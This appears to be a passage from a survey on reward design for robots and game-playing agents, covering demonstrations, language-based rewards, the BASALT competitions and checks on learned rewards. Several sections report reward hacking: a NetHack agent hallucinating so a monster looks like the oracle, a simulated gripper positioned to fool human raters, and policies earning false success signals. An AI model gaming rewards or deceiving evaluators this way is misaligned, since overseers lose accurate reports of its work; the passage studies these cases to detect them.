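In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined 242 preferences about the cup's tilt and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. They trained the model on 40 of these and then adapted it to 30 others. Five demonstrations per preference were enough for good results, though that still makes 200 demonstrations for 40 preferences. A reward model given the instruction but no marks needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do as well, and deleting the numbers required up to 33% more data.

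These results measure how often the learned reward picks the better of two new paths, not how often a robot completes a task. Vague instructions, such as "Stay close" or just "Table", also caused more trouble than clear ones, and GPT-5 recovered their intended meaning 76.4% of the time. For the training runs, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of answers, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the right answers.

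For a test with a real Franka arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used the learned reward to choose the best path from a set of recordings. The gap between the chosen paths and the true best was 44.8% smaller than with the model without marks. The researchers did not compare the learned reward with an engineered one. The method also needs the position of every object, as a hand-written reward would.

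### Correcting the robot in words

A user may notice what matters only after seeing the robot get it wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which accepts typed corrections. FLEX keeps a list of features, such as the distance from a bowl, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of them:

$$R=\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2+\dots$$

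Corrections change the list of features $\phi_i$, and demonstrations set the weights $\theta_i$. If the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first adds the distance from the laptop to the list. It then extends this feature to all electronic devices, so the user doesn't have to repeat the correction for a phone. Finally, it removes features that don't matter, such as the distance from the bowl.

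The tests scored paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. In seven situations on a small grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. When the same language model rewrote the whole list from a single prompt, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest in the simplest situation. Splitting the edit into three steps evidently made the language model more reliable.

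Twelve people then tried FLEX with a simulated Franka arm, typing five corrections in a row. They rated it above ALGAE for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding side effects. But the researchers had assigned each preference in advance and showed the correct path beside the robot's path. A person at home would have to notice the mistake without that help. The researchers later combined typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

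FLEX can't use everything a person types. For example, it ignores the part of a message that says "Stay even further away from the laptop" because that is about the weight of a feature already on the list. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which helps with spilled coffee but not with an unusual personal preference.

### Rewriting a prompt to prevent false successes

Demonstrations can also clarify an instruction for a VLM that judges success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* improved the prompt for the lid-on-pot task this way. Its method, Demo2Reward, used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on the real robot.

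A program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, so a recording of 100 steps yields 100 clips. Labels in the demonstrations show which clips end in success. On a real robot, a person supplies these labels. A second VLM receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the wrong judgements, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it improves the score

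$$\text{score}=\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge calls unfinished, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it calls finished. The search runs for 100 rounds.

On a simulated task of picking up a can and putting it in place, the judge using the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips but only 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of about 1.007. An instruction that made the judge always answer "no" would score 1.000, almost as high. The search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so the researchers ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

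Giving up almost a third of the true successes mostly slows learning down, because the successful behaviour still earns a reward in the other attempts, whereas a false success rewards a failure.

The drop from 26.1% to zero is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from the same three demonstrations that guided the search. All three demonstrations also succeed, so they include none of the failures that a policy produces during training.

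Training results are better evidence. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, training with the original instruction steadily raised the rewards, but the policy never completed the task. With Demo2Reward, success rates across four such Meta-World tasks rose by up to 40%, and on one task they came close to those of a policy trained on the benchmark's own success test, which itself peaked at 60% to 80%. Training with RoboReward's scores did not lead to success on any of the four tasks. However, the demonstrations came from scripted controllers, so a program that could do each task already existed.

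The winning instructions can be odd. One described a blue stick as red because of how the gripper lined up with it in the image. An instruction that closely fits one camera view may stop working if the view or lighting changes. The researchers suggest recording demonstrations from several viewpoints.

### Starting close to success

In HIL-SERL, the system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrations have nothing to do with defining success. A success classifier does that and supplies a yes/no reward. The demonstrations help the policy reach its first rewards:

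1. An operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and records 20 to 30 successful attempts.
2. The robot practises. Each training batch takes half of its steps from the demonstrations and half from practice.
3. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over for a moment and then lets it continue.
4. The program adds these corrections to both sets of data, but the policy's own steps only to the practice data.
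5. The operator steps in less and less as the policy improves.

Every batch can therefore include rewarded steps, even before the robot has succeeded on its own. The learning algorithm passes their value back to earlier steps. In the memory-module insertion task, the discount factor is 0.97 and the robot takes 10 steps a second, so a state one second before success is worth $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$, and a state five seconds before success is worth about 0.22. The estimated value rises along the demonstrated route, which gives the policy much of the guidance of a dense reward without anyone having to write one. Demonstrations gave the Atari agents a similar start in Montezuma's Revenge.

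The corrections work best when they are short. If the operator keeps finishing the task for the robot, the algorithm overestimates how good the robot's position was before the operator took over, and training can become unstable.

The table gives success rates over 100 trials per task. The imitation policies learned by copying people and received no reward.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
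|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit the first side panel of a shelf | 2 hours | 77% | 100% |
| Fit the second side panel | 1.75 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel | 1 hour | 35% | 100% |
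| Mount a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

These are some of the best results from any method that trains on a real robot. The paper's summary gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six hours. Even 100 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of 3%, so a factory would want a longer test. The conditions were also narrow. For the memory module, the starting position varied by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and the researchers did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

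The comparison with imitation is unusually fair. For ten of the twelve tasks, the imitation policy was trained with HG-DAgger, which also lets an operator take over but teaches the policy to copy the corrections. HG-DAgger used as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections. The difference in results therefore comes mainly from learning by reward rather than extra human help.

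Training with reward also makes the robot faster, because discounting makes an earlier success worth more, whereas imitation does not reward a policy for working faster than its teacher. HIL-SERL inserted the memory module in an average of 4.8 seconds, against 8.3 for imitation. With the discount factor of 0.97, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and success after 8.3 seconds about 0.08.

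#### Demonstrations without corrections

On three tasks, the researchers tested how much each kind of human help contributes.

| Training | Memory module | Dashboard part | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The yes/no reward was useless by itself, as it had been for the simulated cabinet door. Adding demonstrations solved the flipping task completely but didn't help with the dashboard. The dashboard task involves two arms and several pins that have to line up, so a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, and corrections show it how to recover. For contact-heavy tasks, having an operator correct the robot during practice therefore probably helps more than collecting ten times as many demonstrations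 beforehand.

None of the policies trained on an engineered dense reward, which the researchers considered too slow to design and, for some tasks, infeasible. The policies reached success rates of 100%, so a dense reward could not have raised success rates in these trials, but it might have shortened training or reduced the number of corrections. For tasks that involve grasping, however, HIL-SERL included one hand-written reward term, a small penalty for using the gripper.

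The code is public, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) has since used it as a baseline on a different arm, with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks.

#### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

The source of the reward can differ even within one system. HIL-SERL used a classifier to give the reward for every task in the table except Jenga, where a person judged each attempt after it ended. The robot practised for 10,000 steps in attempts of 20 steps each, so the person made about 500 judgements in an hour and a quarter. Counting only the 30 demonstrations would miss most of this human input. Human judgements are also worth checking for in other systems that learn on real robots, such as *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025).

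### Improving a policy that already works

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task. If an imitation policy already succeeds some of the time, another option is to improve it. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* leaves the imitation policy unchanged and uses a sparse reward to train a second policy that adjusts its movements. On real robots, success rose from 14–23% to about 64% after 15 to 76 minutes of practice.

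An older method of the same type did much worse in the HIL-SERL tests. It reached 97% at flipping but 0% with the memory module and the dashboard part, where it started from imitation policies that succeeded 12% and 35% of the time. The newer method began from similar success rates, so weak starting policies can't fully explain the failures. The tasks and learning algorithms also differ, and precise insertion leaves little room for error while a policy explores.

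The robotics company Physical Intelligence applies the idea to a much larger policy in *π*0.6* (2025). Its training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, along with reward feedback. From these data it estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out than what the policy would normally do from that point. The policy receives this estimate as an extra input during training. Because the input marks poor attempts as poor, the policy can learn from them without copying them.

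Physical Intelligence reports that the robot folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made drinks with a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how much work the robot did in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. Halving could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and only the second would suit an unsupervised robot. RECAP also starts from a policy pretrained on a large amount of other data, so the total data it needs can't be fairly compared with HIL-SERL's 20 demonstrations.

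### When demonstrations are the wrong choice

Demonstrations don't help with movements that nobody can steer a robot through, such as Hopper's backflip, so comparisons work better for these. Comparisons also suit preferences of degree, such as how far the cup should stay from the laptop, if the user knows the right distance only when they see it.

Some movements, such as the swing of a whip, are too fast for an operator to correct midway, so the Jenga policy learned from demonstrations and practice alone. Imitating 50 demonstrations succeeded only 8% of the time, but a policy that started from 30 and then practiced reached 100%. Demonstrations can be a useful starting point even if copying them works badly, provided that they contain some successes.

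Recording more demonstrations is often a poor remedy when imitation falls short. In the flipping task, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, while an hour of practice with a reward brought the policy's success rate to 100%.

Some learning methods also keep the policy too close to its demonstrations. One method chooses at each step between an imitated action and a newly learned one. Even with 200 demonstrations, its success rate was 75% with the memory module but 0% with the dashboard part. HIL-SERL learns from demonstrations but doesn't require the policy to resemble them, so the policy can drop a person's habits when other actions earn more reward.

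## Goals in words for agents that play video games

Agents can practise far faster in a game than on a real robot. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack at about 20,000 frames a second on one graphics card and 20 processor cores. A billion frames take about 14 hours at that speed, while a robot taking ten steps a second would need more than three years to take a billion steps.

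Many games also keep a score. Researchers can hide the score from one agent, train another on it and compare the two, as they did with the Atari agents trained from human comparisons. But in Minecraft, players gather materials and build whatever they like, so no score measures whether a house looks good.

Even when a game has a score, it may be a poor reward. *Montezuma's Revenge* gives no points until the player has crossed most of a room full of hazards and reached a key. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard agent scored zero after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. A sentence about how to cross the room could give the agent some of the guidance that the score doesn't.

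### Extra reward for following an instruction

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this a year before their work on robot arms. One instruction was "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Their method, LEARN, works as follows:

1. Online workers watch three-second clips of people playing and type an instruction for each clip.
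2. A program works out how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions.
3. A network learns to tell whether an instruction and a set of action frequencies belong together.
4. During practice, the network compares the agent's actions so far with the user's instruction, and the result becomes an extra reward.

The clips came from 20 recordings. After removing useless answers such as "Good game!", Goyal and colleagues had 6,870 instructions for about 2,700 clips. They made mismatched examples by pairing an instruction with either a different clip or random action frequencies.

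Write $f_t$ for the action frequencies up to step $t$. The network gives a probability $p_R$ that they are related to the instruction and a probability $p_U$ that they are not. The difference serves as a potential, and the extra reward has the shaping form from the first section:

$$\phi(f_t)=p_R(f_t)-p_U(f_t),\qquad F_t=\gamma\,\phi(f_t)-\phi(f_{t-1})$$

Suppose the network rates the agent's actions as related with probability 0.80, so the potential is 0.60. If a step to the left raises the probability to 0.82, the potential becomes 0.64, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the step earns about 0.03.

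The agent had to get from one fixed point to another in each of 15 test tasks. All agents received a reward of 1 for arriving, and one of the two groups also received the language reward. After 500,000 steps, agents without the language reward had completed an average of 903 episodes, and agents with it had completed 1,529. Goyal and colleagues report a 60% improvement, though their totals give 69%. Agents with the language reward reached 903 episodes after about 358,000 steps.

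An average like this depends heavily on the easy tasks, because an agent can complete an easy task thousands of times and a hard one only rarely. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Language significantly sped up learning on 11 of the 15 tasks, slowed it on one and made no clear difference on three. None of the agents trained on a dense hand-written reward, so the test shows that a sentence improves on a sparse reward but not how it compares with a carefully engineered one.

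The network gets no input from the screen, so it can connect "left" with the action for moving left but can't detect whether there is a skull to jump over. It also ignores the order of the actions, so it treats "go left, then down" and "go down, then left" as the same. This was enough for Montezuma's Revenge because most objects there can be used in only one way. The word "jump" was a problem because players usually jump while moving sideways, and people use the same word for jumping left, right or straight up. On the task where language slowed learning, two of the three instructions contained "jump".

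The wording of the instructions also mattered. In one task the agent had to go left and then down a ladder. Two of the instructions mentioned going down and sped up learning significantly. The third left it out, so the language reward discouraged moving down and the benefit disappeared. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extends LEARN and reports more completed episodes than the original on 15 tasks from the same game.

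### Learning from narrated Minecraft videos

LEARN needed instructions written for its own game. For Minecraft, similar descriptions already exist because many players record themselves and explain what they are doing. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 730,000 of these YouTube videos, totalling 33 years of footage. MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 short clips from them, paired with the words spoken at the time.

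MineCLIP starts from CLIP and keeps its method of scoring how well a picture and a text match, but it scores the last 16 frames instead of a single image. To turn the score into a reward, a program gives MineCLIP the goal together with some other sentences. For "shear a sheep", these might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". If $P_G$ is the probability that the goal fits the clip best and $N$ is the number of sentences, the reward is

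$$r=\max\left(P_G-\frac1N,\;0\right)$$

With four sentences, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so the reward is the probability minus 0.25, or zero if the result is negative. A probability of 0.70 gives a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.20 gives none. Without the subtraction, the success rate for milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%.

This reward works badly when the target does not move. An agent sent to find a portal could collect reward by staring at one from a distance. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in $P_G$ from one step to the next, so the agent got no reward for staring.

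They also had to make the agent move more smoothly. An agent in training jerks the camera around, and the video looks so unlike human play that MineCLIP's scores become unreliable.

#### Against hand-written rewards

Eight of the tasks had a success test and a hand-written dense reward. For example, the reward for milking a cow gave 200 points for getting the milk and 10 for each unit of distance the agent got closer to the cow than its previous closest point. This reward used exact distances from the simulator. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, with 200 test episodes each.

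| Task | MineCLIP and success test | Hand-written dense reward | Success test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

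MineCLIP clearly beat the hand-written reward at hunting cows but did much worse with sheep. Over all eight tasks, MineCLIP averaged 37% and the hand-written reward 45%. Fan and colleagues call the two rewards comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference ($p=0.40$). But a test on only eight tasks could easily miss a real difference when results vary this much. For milking, for example, the standard deviation between runs was about 40 percentage points with either reward.

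They also count three tasks on which MineCLIP did better. The third is fighting a zombie, where a simpler version that averages the 16 frames and ignores their order reached 72.3%. That version failed almost completely on the animal tasks, and a user couldn't know in advance which version to choose.

On these eight tasks, the agents in the first column received MineCLIP's reward plus a bonus from the programmed success test. The sentence therefore replaced only the dense part of the reward, and the program still defined success. Agents trained with ordinary CLIP instead of MineCLIP never succeeded, perhaps because things in Minecraft, such as cows, look so little like real ones.

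#### Tasks without a success test

On four other tasks, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward. Agents dug a hole in 92% of episodes and laid a carpet in 98%, but found a portal in only 37% and an ocean in 33%. MineCLIP was also used to classify episodes as successes, so a policy that had learned to exploit MineCLIP's mistakes would have scored well.

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's classifications with human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts per task. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that are reported, was at least 97 out of 100 on every task. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out exploitation, because people chose the attempts in the test and didn't take them from the final policies.

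Agreement was lower for more complicated goals. On YouTube clips of people building a house, F1 was only 64. A judge that always answered "success" would score 67 if half the clips were successes. MineCLIP would therefore be a poor reward for house building, even though a user can state that goal in words.

An agent may also need more training to follow a new instruction. An agent trained on all 12 tasks succeeded in 1.3% of episodes when first told to hunt pigs. After further training with MineCLIP's reward, it succeeded in 46%, while a new agent given the same amount of training stayed at zero.

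### Letting a language model suggest the goals

With MineCLIP, a person still has to choose each goal. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose the goals instead in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their method, ELLM, prepares an agent for later tasks by having it practise any goal that seems sensible. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

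At each step, a program describes the scene in words and lists the available verbs. OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, then suggests goals such as chopping a tree. A second program describes what the agent did. If this description is similar enough to a suggested goal, the agent receives a reward equal to the similarity, but only once per episode for each goal. Without this limit, the agent could keep repeating one easy goal.

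The game Crafter has a list of achievements that the agent never sees. ELLM's agents unlocked about six per episode, without anyone listing the goals for them. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, because many new things in the game are useless. Agents with a hand-coded reward for exactly the sensible goals unlocked nine.

About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. The others included goals that made no sense or didn't fit the scene. Nearly a third of the goals that earned the agent rewards made no sense. Missing suggestions can cause longer-lasting problems than bad ones. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never earned a reward for making one.

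Du and colleagues had also changed Crafter by making fights easier, reducing the wood needed for a table and replacing the general-purpose "do" action with specific ones such as "eat zombie". The last change increased the number of useless actions the agent could try, which makes a language model's common sense more valuable.

ELLM also depends on the descriptions, which in Crafter came from the game's exact state. When a network trained on 1,747 labelled examples replaced the program that described the agent's actions, performance dropped but remained fairly good. Its descriptions often included achievements that had not happened. Du and colleagues point out that in some settings, training such a network could take more work than writing the reward by hand.

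A second test used Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies misplaced objects. ELLM used the language model to predict whether each object belonged in each place. In the two rooms where the model identified at least 85% of the correct places, ELLM's agents tidied far better than agents rewarded for novelty. In the other two rooms, the model identified only 50% and 67%, and the advantage was smaller or absent.

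### Comparing messages in NetHack

NetHack describes events itself. On 10% to 20% of screens it prints a message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", so a language model can judge the game without anyone having to build a captioning program. Motif uses these messages to train a reward model:

1. A program draws pairs of messages from recorded games.
2. Llama 2, an openly available language model, chooses the message that suggests better progress or answers that neither does.
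3. A network learns a reward from about 500,000 such choices, with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. An agent practises with this reward, alone or added to the game's own.

The network stays fixed during practice. If $\hat r$ is its rating of a message and $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, the agent receives

$$r=\frac{\hat r}{N^3}$$

when $\hat r$ is in the upper half of all ratings, and nothing otherwise. The second appearance of a message therefore earns an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Without this correction, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't allow them to use.

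The short instruction to Llama 2 expressed a preference for agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Agents trained only on the resulting reward achieved a higher game score, averaged over ten runs, than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still. The method also worked well without the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, though less well than with it.

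The score-trained agent did worse even though it was trained on the same measure used to test it. It hurried down the dungeon for quick points and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while Motif's agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Llama 2 also preferred messages about opened doors and hidden passages. Finding these earns few points by itself but leads to places where the agent can earn more, so Motif's agent was rewarded for useful steps long before they raised its score.

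The comparison is limited because Motif's data came from games played by other agents, each trained on the score for a billion steps. Those agents' skill seems to have mattered little, however. The results barely changed when Klissarov and colleagues removed all games with scores above 700, and Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents that had produced the data.

Users can also steer the agent by changing the prompt. Compared with a prompt without hints, one that favoured gold led to 106% more gold, and one that favoured combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt also raised the reward for the game's message asking the player to confirm an attack on their own pet dog.

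Motif's agents, trained with the ordinary prompt, killed the pet in 33.4% of games, with large differences between runs. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4%, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that the player could have scored. The prompt and the language model added a preference that the score's designers had left out, much as human raters did for the robot that walked on one leg.

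#### Dreaming of the oracle

One NetHack task is to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent receives 50 points for reaching her and nothing before that. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress. When Klissarov and colleagues added Motif's reward, the success rate rose to about 30%.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking. If the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the oracle, and the game's test counted the task as complete.

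The hand-written success test was at fault because it only checked whether a character next to the agent looked like the oracle. Agents trained on that test alone never exploited this flaw because they lacked the skill to survive that long. Adding Motif's reward taught agents to fight and stay alive, and the test then rewarded them for misusing those skills. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the agents behaved acceptably under each reward alone but not under both together.

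Small changes to the prompt or the test made a large difference. With a reworded prompt that meant much the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. With the original prompt and a test that didn't count hallucinations, it also found her, though less than 30% of the time. In ordinary play for score, the same rewording had no clear effect, probably because many ways of playing lead to a good score.

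*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) includes versions in which the language model labels single messages as helpful or unhelpful instead of comparing two. *MaestroMotif* (2024) trains several skills. A user can then type a new task, and the system combines the skills to carry it out without training a new policy. The messages alone did not give the language model enough context to reward each skill separately, so the method needs further information about the game.

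### Reward code that learns from deaths

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the reward for Minecraft as code instead of training a reward model. The code can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the agent's inventory, its health and where it has been.

Eureka searches through many reward programs at once, while Auto MC-Reward revises a single program, using GPT-4 in three roles. In the first, GPT-4 writes the code. In the second, it reviews the code up to three times before training, checking for bugs and misunderstandings of the game. In the third, it reads the final moments of failed attempts and suggests changes.

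GPT-4 doesn't choose the size of the rewards. Each program has two parts, and only their signs count:

$$R=\operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse})+0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

The sparse part of the reward covers success and disasters such as death, while the dense part covers steps on the way to success. An agent receives 1 for finding a diamond and 0.1 for moving in a useful direction. This means GPT-4 doesn't have to tune weights, but ten steps that look useful earn as much as a diamond.

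In the search for diamonds underground, the first program rewarded movement, so the agent walked back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward reaching new locations. The agent then kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. In response, the agent looked straight up or down, where it saw no lava but couldn't find diamonds either. Once the code also restricted the angle of view, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

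All of these problems appeared only after training, as often happens with hand-written rewards. Auto MC-Reward automates the search for them in the failed attempts.

Li and colleagues report that agents trained with their method were better at finding diamonds, trees and animals than agents trained with a sparse reward or existing dense rewards. Their agent succeeded in 36.5% of attempts at the full task, which requires gathering materials, making tools and digging for a diamond. Getting a diamond is still an easy goal to define, because a program can check whether the agent has one.

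### The BASALT competitions

The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 used Minecraft tasks that no program could check. Entrants received no reward function. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers' proposal, contrasts this with MineRL Diamond, an existing competition that gave entrants a known reward function.

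*Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) gives the wording of three of the four tasks from 2021:

- Find a cave and end the episode inside it.
- Build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a place from which to take a scenic picture of it.
- In a village, build a pen next to a house and put two animals of the same kind in it.

These tasks are difficult for different reasons. A person can easily recognise a cave, but the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished, because no success test ends the episode. "Beautiful" and "scenic" are matters of taste. The pen has to meet several requirements at once, and an agent could meet them all and still damage the house.

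For each task, entrants received starter code and 40 to 80 human demonstrations to imitate, some of which did not complete the task. They could collect up to 10 hours of additional human feedback and had four days of training time in total for all four tasks. If each comparison took four seconds, as it does with short clips, 10 hours would provide 9,000 comparisons. Judging a waterfall takes longer, so the real number would be much smaller.

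The feedback could be anything that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after at most half an hour of instruction. The aim was to use people's time efficiently, whereas MineRL Diamond limited how much agents could practice in the game.

*BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset built around the BASALT competition, explains why the competition tests learning from people better than most benchmarks do. A method can do well at an Atari game by maximising the score and ignoring human feedback, but BASALT entrants need information from people even to identify the task.

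#### Who won, and against whom

According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different approaches and performed about equally well overall. Each did well on different tasks, so no single way of using human feedback was best for caves, waterfalls and pens alike. The competition also had fewer entrants than MineRL Diamond, so the entries were a limited sample of what was possible at the time.

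The 2022 competition focused on adapting large pretrained models with human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how people judged the agents' attempts and the organisers ranked the entries with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. Like a chess rating, a TrueSkill rating rises with wins over strong opponents, and it has no fixed maximum to show that an agent has done a task perfectly, such as making a waterfall.

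First place in BASALT shows that judges preferred an agent to the other entries, but not how close it came to human performance. To measure that, judges have to compare the agent's attempts with recordings of people doing the same task, without knowing which is which. BEDD's demonstrations by experienced Minecraft players could be used for this comparison. Readers can check a claim of near-human performance on BASALT by looking for the human players' rating in the same table.

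Human judging is slow, which limited the competition to four tasks. MineDojo lists 1,560 creative tasks and proposes MineCLIP as an automatic judge for them. MineCLIP's poor agreement with people on house building suggests that neither human nor automatic judging can yet replace the other.

### Trained, imitating or prompted

A BASALT result also provides little evidence about rewards in particular, because the rules allowed any method. An agent that follows a typed instruction in Minecraft may have learned to do so with or without a reward.

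VPT, which appeared at about the same time as MineDojo, learned to play Minecraft by imitating players in YouTube videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first trained a network to infer the keys, using recordings of contractors' play and key presses. They then trained the agent to copy the inferred keys. Fan and colleagues suggest that MineCLIP's reward could improve such an agent.

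Other systems prompt a language model to plan or play, without training a new policy for the task. To plan, the model breaks the task into steps that existing skills or hand-written scripts carry out. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues had a language model play NetHack, and it made no progress. They did little work on the prompt, and newer models may do much better.

Many systems combine these methods. Fan and colleagues trained their agent for 12 tasks by having it imitate successful attempts from earlier training with rewards. What a typed goal contributes to training depends on whether the agent learned from its own practice and on what supplied the reward.

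Google DeepMind announced *SIMA 2* in November 2025. It is built on Gemini, a large pretrained model, and plays various three-dimensional games, including *No Man's Sky*. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, could follow only simple commands, but SIMA 2 accepts complex instructions in words and pictures, works towards broader goals and talks with the user about what it is doing.

Its training in new games resembles ELLM. Gemini proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and Gemini scores the attempts. DeepMind reports that the agent can learn new skills this way in a game it has not seen before, without a person setting tasks or writing a reward. ELLM, by contrast, needed a text description of every scene and action, and rewarded only the similarity between two sentences.

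Gemini both sets the tasks and scores them, which carries the same risk as having one language model write both the reward and the success measure. People therefore still need to watch the agent play to confirm its new skills.

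## Testing whether the agent learned the intended task

During training, the reward rises whether a policy learns the task or learns to exploit the reward. The reward curve can look identical in both cases, so someone has to check the robot's behaviour in another way.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the clip-comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its attempts from video, and the policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters could not tell the difference because a single camera view did not show depth. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

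In the nut-and-peg task from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged success, and the rewards rose even though the policy never succeeded. The VLM often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut, so a policy could earn rewards by only lifting it. The researchers could tell that the rewards were false because the simulator had its own success test, which the agent never received. With a physical robot, a person would have had to watch to see whether the task was completed.

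### Checks before and during training

A user can look for such problems in five steps:

1. Collect recordings of successes, failures and near misses, keep them out of the reward model's training data, and score them.
2. Use the scores to set the threshold above which an attempt counts as a success.
3. Once training starts, regularly watch the episodes with the highest reward.
4. Have a person judge a random sample of episodes without seeing the reward, and compare the judgements with the reward over time.
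5. When the policy has changed a lot, score recordings of its new behaviour and check the threshold again.

What the test can reveal depends largely on the recordings it uses. Besides successful attempts, Zhang and colleagues call for ones in which the robot fails, stalls, undoes its own work or recovers from a mistake. Some recordings should be impossible to judge, for example because the arm blocks the view. A model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

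Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, created hard test cases by making simple edits to video game recordings and their instructions. They reversed successful clips, cut off the second half of a two-part task, swapped the order of the parts, and negated the instructions. Reward models based on CLIP gave high scores to these mismatched pairs of clips and instructions, even though their training had included similar examples.

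The number of failures used to test the detector matters too. If a detector labels none of 60 failures as successes, its true rate of false successes could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures with no false successes.

Watching the highest-scoring episodes is efficient because training steers the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward scores too highly. VICE-RAQ asks the user about the most likely successes for the same reason. A second camera that the reward model doesn't use also helps. A side view would have made the gap between the gripper and the object obvious.

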